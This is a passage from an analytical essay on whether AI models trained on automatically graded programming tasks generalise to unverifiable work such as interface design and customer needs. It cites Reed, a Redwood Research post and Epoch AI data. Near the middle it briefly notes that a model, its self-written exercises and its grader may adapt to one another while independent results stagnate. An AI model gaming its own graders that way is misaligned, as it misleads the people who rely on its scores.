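That habit ought to help with work that has no automatic grader, but the evidence is selective because the team chose tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had passed. Programs also graded every task in the table. The model could check its compression code independently by comparing the recovered data with the original, but it has no similar way to check whether other programmers will understand the billing library's interface. The exercises listed their requirements, so the model had little need to discover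 what a customer had left out.

### Who supplies the practice?

The writer Tom Reed doubts that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over far. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the material to let them practise most kinds of work. Pretraining text contains much advice about running a company but few records of each decision and its result. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", Reed writes, referring to a company's second major round of investment. He compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

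Reed argues that learning from fewer examples, one common reply to this, doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. He also doubts the other common reply, that companies will simulate the missing experience, because many customers don't know what they want until somebody offers it to them. Only real use can reveal that, so he expects progress outside programming to depend on companies deploying models and collecting the results. He is mainly arguing against the idea that AI systems could automate AI research inside a data centre and then quickly become superhuman at everything else.

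Reed treats programming as an exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. That holds for correcting the leap-year function but not for deciding how to lay out a bill, since the project's history records the layout the team chose but seldom whether customers understood it. Software engineering includes both kinds of work, so if Reed is right, models will improve quickly at the first and slowly at the second. Part of his evidence is that the maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

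Reed's strongest claim looks too strong after the Surge results, which appeared five months later. Models improved at long projects they had not practised, and Reed had written that he'd seen no compelling evidence of such generalisation. But those projects were still automatically graded programming tasks, so the results don't contradict his claims about customers. Engineering practice material can also come from sources other than deployment. Companies already hold years of design reviews and incident reports, though only for the designs they chose. Reed accepts that a laboratory could also set up its own businesses and record the work, which would be slow and expensive.

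The 2025 post from Redwood Research addresses a narrower question: whether ability would jump suddenly once laboratories replaced their poor training environments with good ones, as some people expected. The post argues that it probably wouldn't, because laboratories had been improving environments all along and the existing rate of progress already included the benefit. Further improvement would help sustain that rate but probably wouldn't increase it. The post calculates that the leading laboratories could afford to spend a billion dollars on a million environments at $1,000 each. Buying and building them would take time, which is another reason to expect gradual gains.

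The post extended the trend and projected that within three years models would complete half of the tasks that take a professional a month. This projection covered only self-contained, easily verified tasks, and the post predicted that ability on them would improve faster than usefulness in real work. Spending a billion dollars on better training exercises could therefore steadily raise scores on every benchmark without much changing how well models handle vague requests.

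### Exercises that a model sets for itself

The shortage of practice material would matter less if a model could write its own exercises. This could work because writing a good exercise often takes less understanding than solving it. A student reading a textbook, for example, can notice a gap in an argument before being able to fill it. If a model turned such gaps into exercises with graders, solving each one would improve its grasp of the subject and help it write harder ones. The general skill it would practise is deciding what to study next, and many copies of the model could practise this at once.

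The main objection is that deciding what to study may not be a general skill. A beginner in structural engineering doesn't know which simplifications are harmless and which could make a bridge collapse. Some training problems, such as an unstable run, look alike in every subject, but noticing that a model has learned a quirk of its simulator instead of how real struts fail requires knowledge of struts. On this view, self-set exercises would work well only in subjects with a simple and accurate measure of success, which are the subjects where RLVR already works.

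Experiments with software give mixed evidence. In *Socratic-SWE*, a model improved by training on repair tasks it set itself, with real tests judging the work. A related method that rewarded agreement with the model's own majority answer did not help. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey many such methods in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* and warn that the model, the exercise writer and the grader may adapt to one another while results on independent tests stagnate or decline.

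If a model wrote its own exercise on cancellations for the billing library and assumed that a customer who cancels on the 29th doesn't pay for that day, its tests would contain the same assumption. More practice would then make the model faster and more consistent at applying a rule that the company never agreed to. The model could avoid this by asking the company, but then the exercise would again depend on a person who knows the answer.

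The Redwood post also predicted that progress would speed up gradually, rather than suddenly once models could build their own environments, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. Developments since then fit that prediction. Agents now package large numbers of old code changes as exercises and test the graders, but most of these exercises start from a fix that a person wrote.

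Another limit on the idea is that learning each new subject this way would take a great deal of computing if models continue to need far more practice than people do. Training one model on structural engineering and having others consult it might take less computing than teaching the subject to every model. The result could be rapid progress in many specialities without any single model becoming good at all of them.

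### Engineers who use the models

We can also look for carry-over in what engineers produce with these models. Epoch AI studied the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. Three language models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up the estimated hours for each person and day.

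In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days (about 69 of 844) contained more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work, compared with 2.0% a year earlier, which represents only two of 101 days. The share was lower in the second half of 2025 than in the spring, so the increase came mostly in 2026. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest on a typical change.

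These changes had passed a stricter test than most benchmark patches do, because the project had merged them. But the hours don't measure time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler. They don't measure value either, because 24 hours' worth of code that no customer needs counts the same as 24 hours' worth that prevents billing errors. The count also doesn't show whether the contributors chose better projects or designed them better.

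The increase also has several possible causes. During that year, the contributors may have gained models with better pretraining as well as more RLVR, and more convenient tools for running several agents at once. They may also have divided their work differently, with one person supervising changes that a small team would once have made. Epoch AI had no comparison group that worked without AI, and none that used models with the same pretraining but no RLVR. Even an accurate estimate of the time saved would therefore not show how much of it came from training on checkable tasks.
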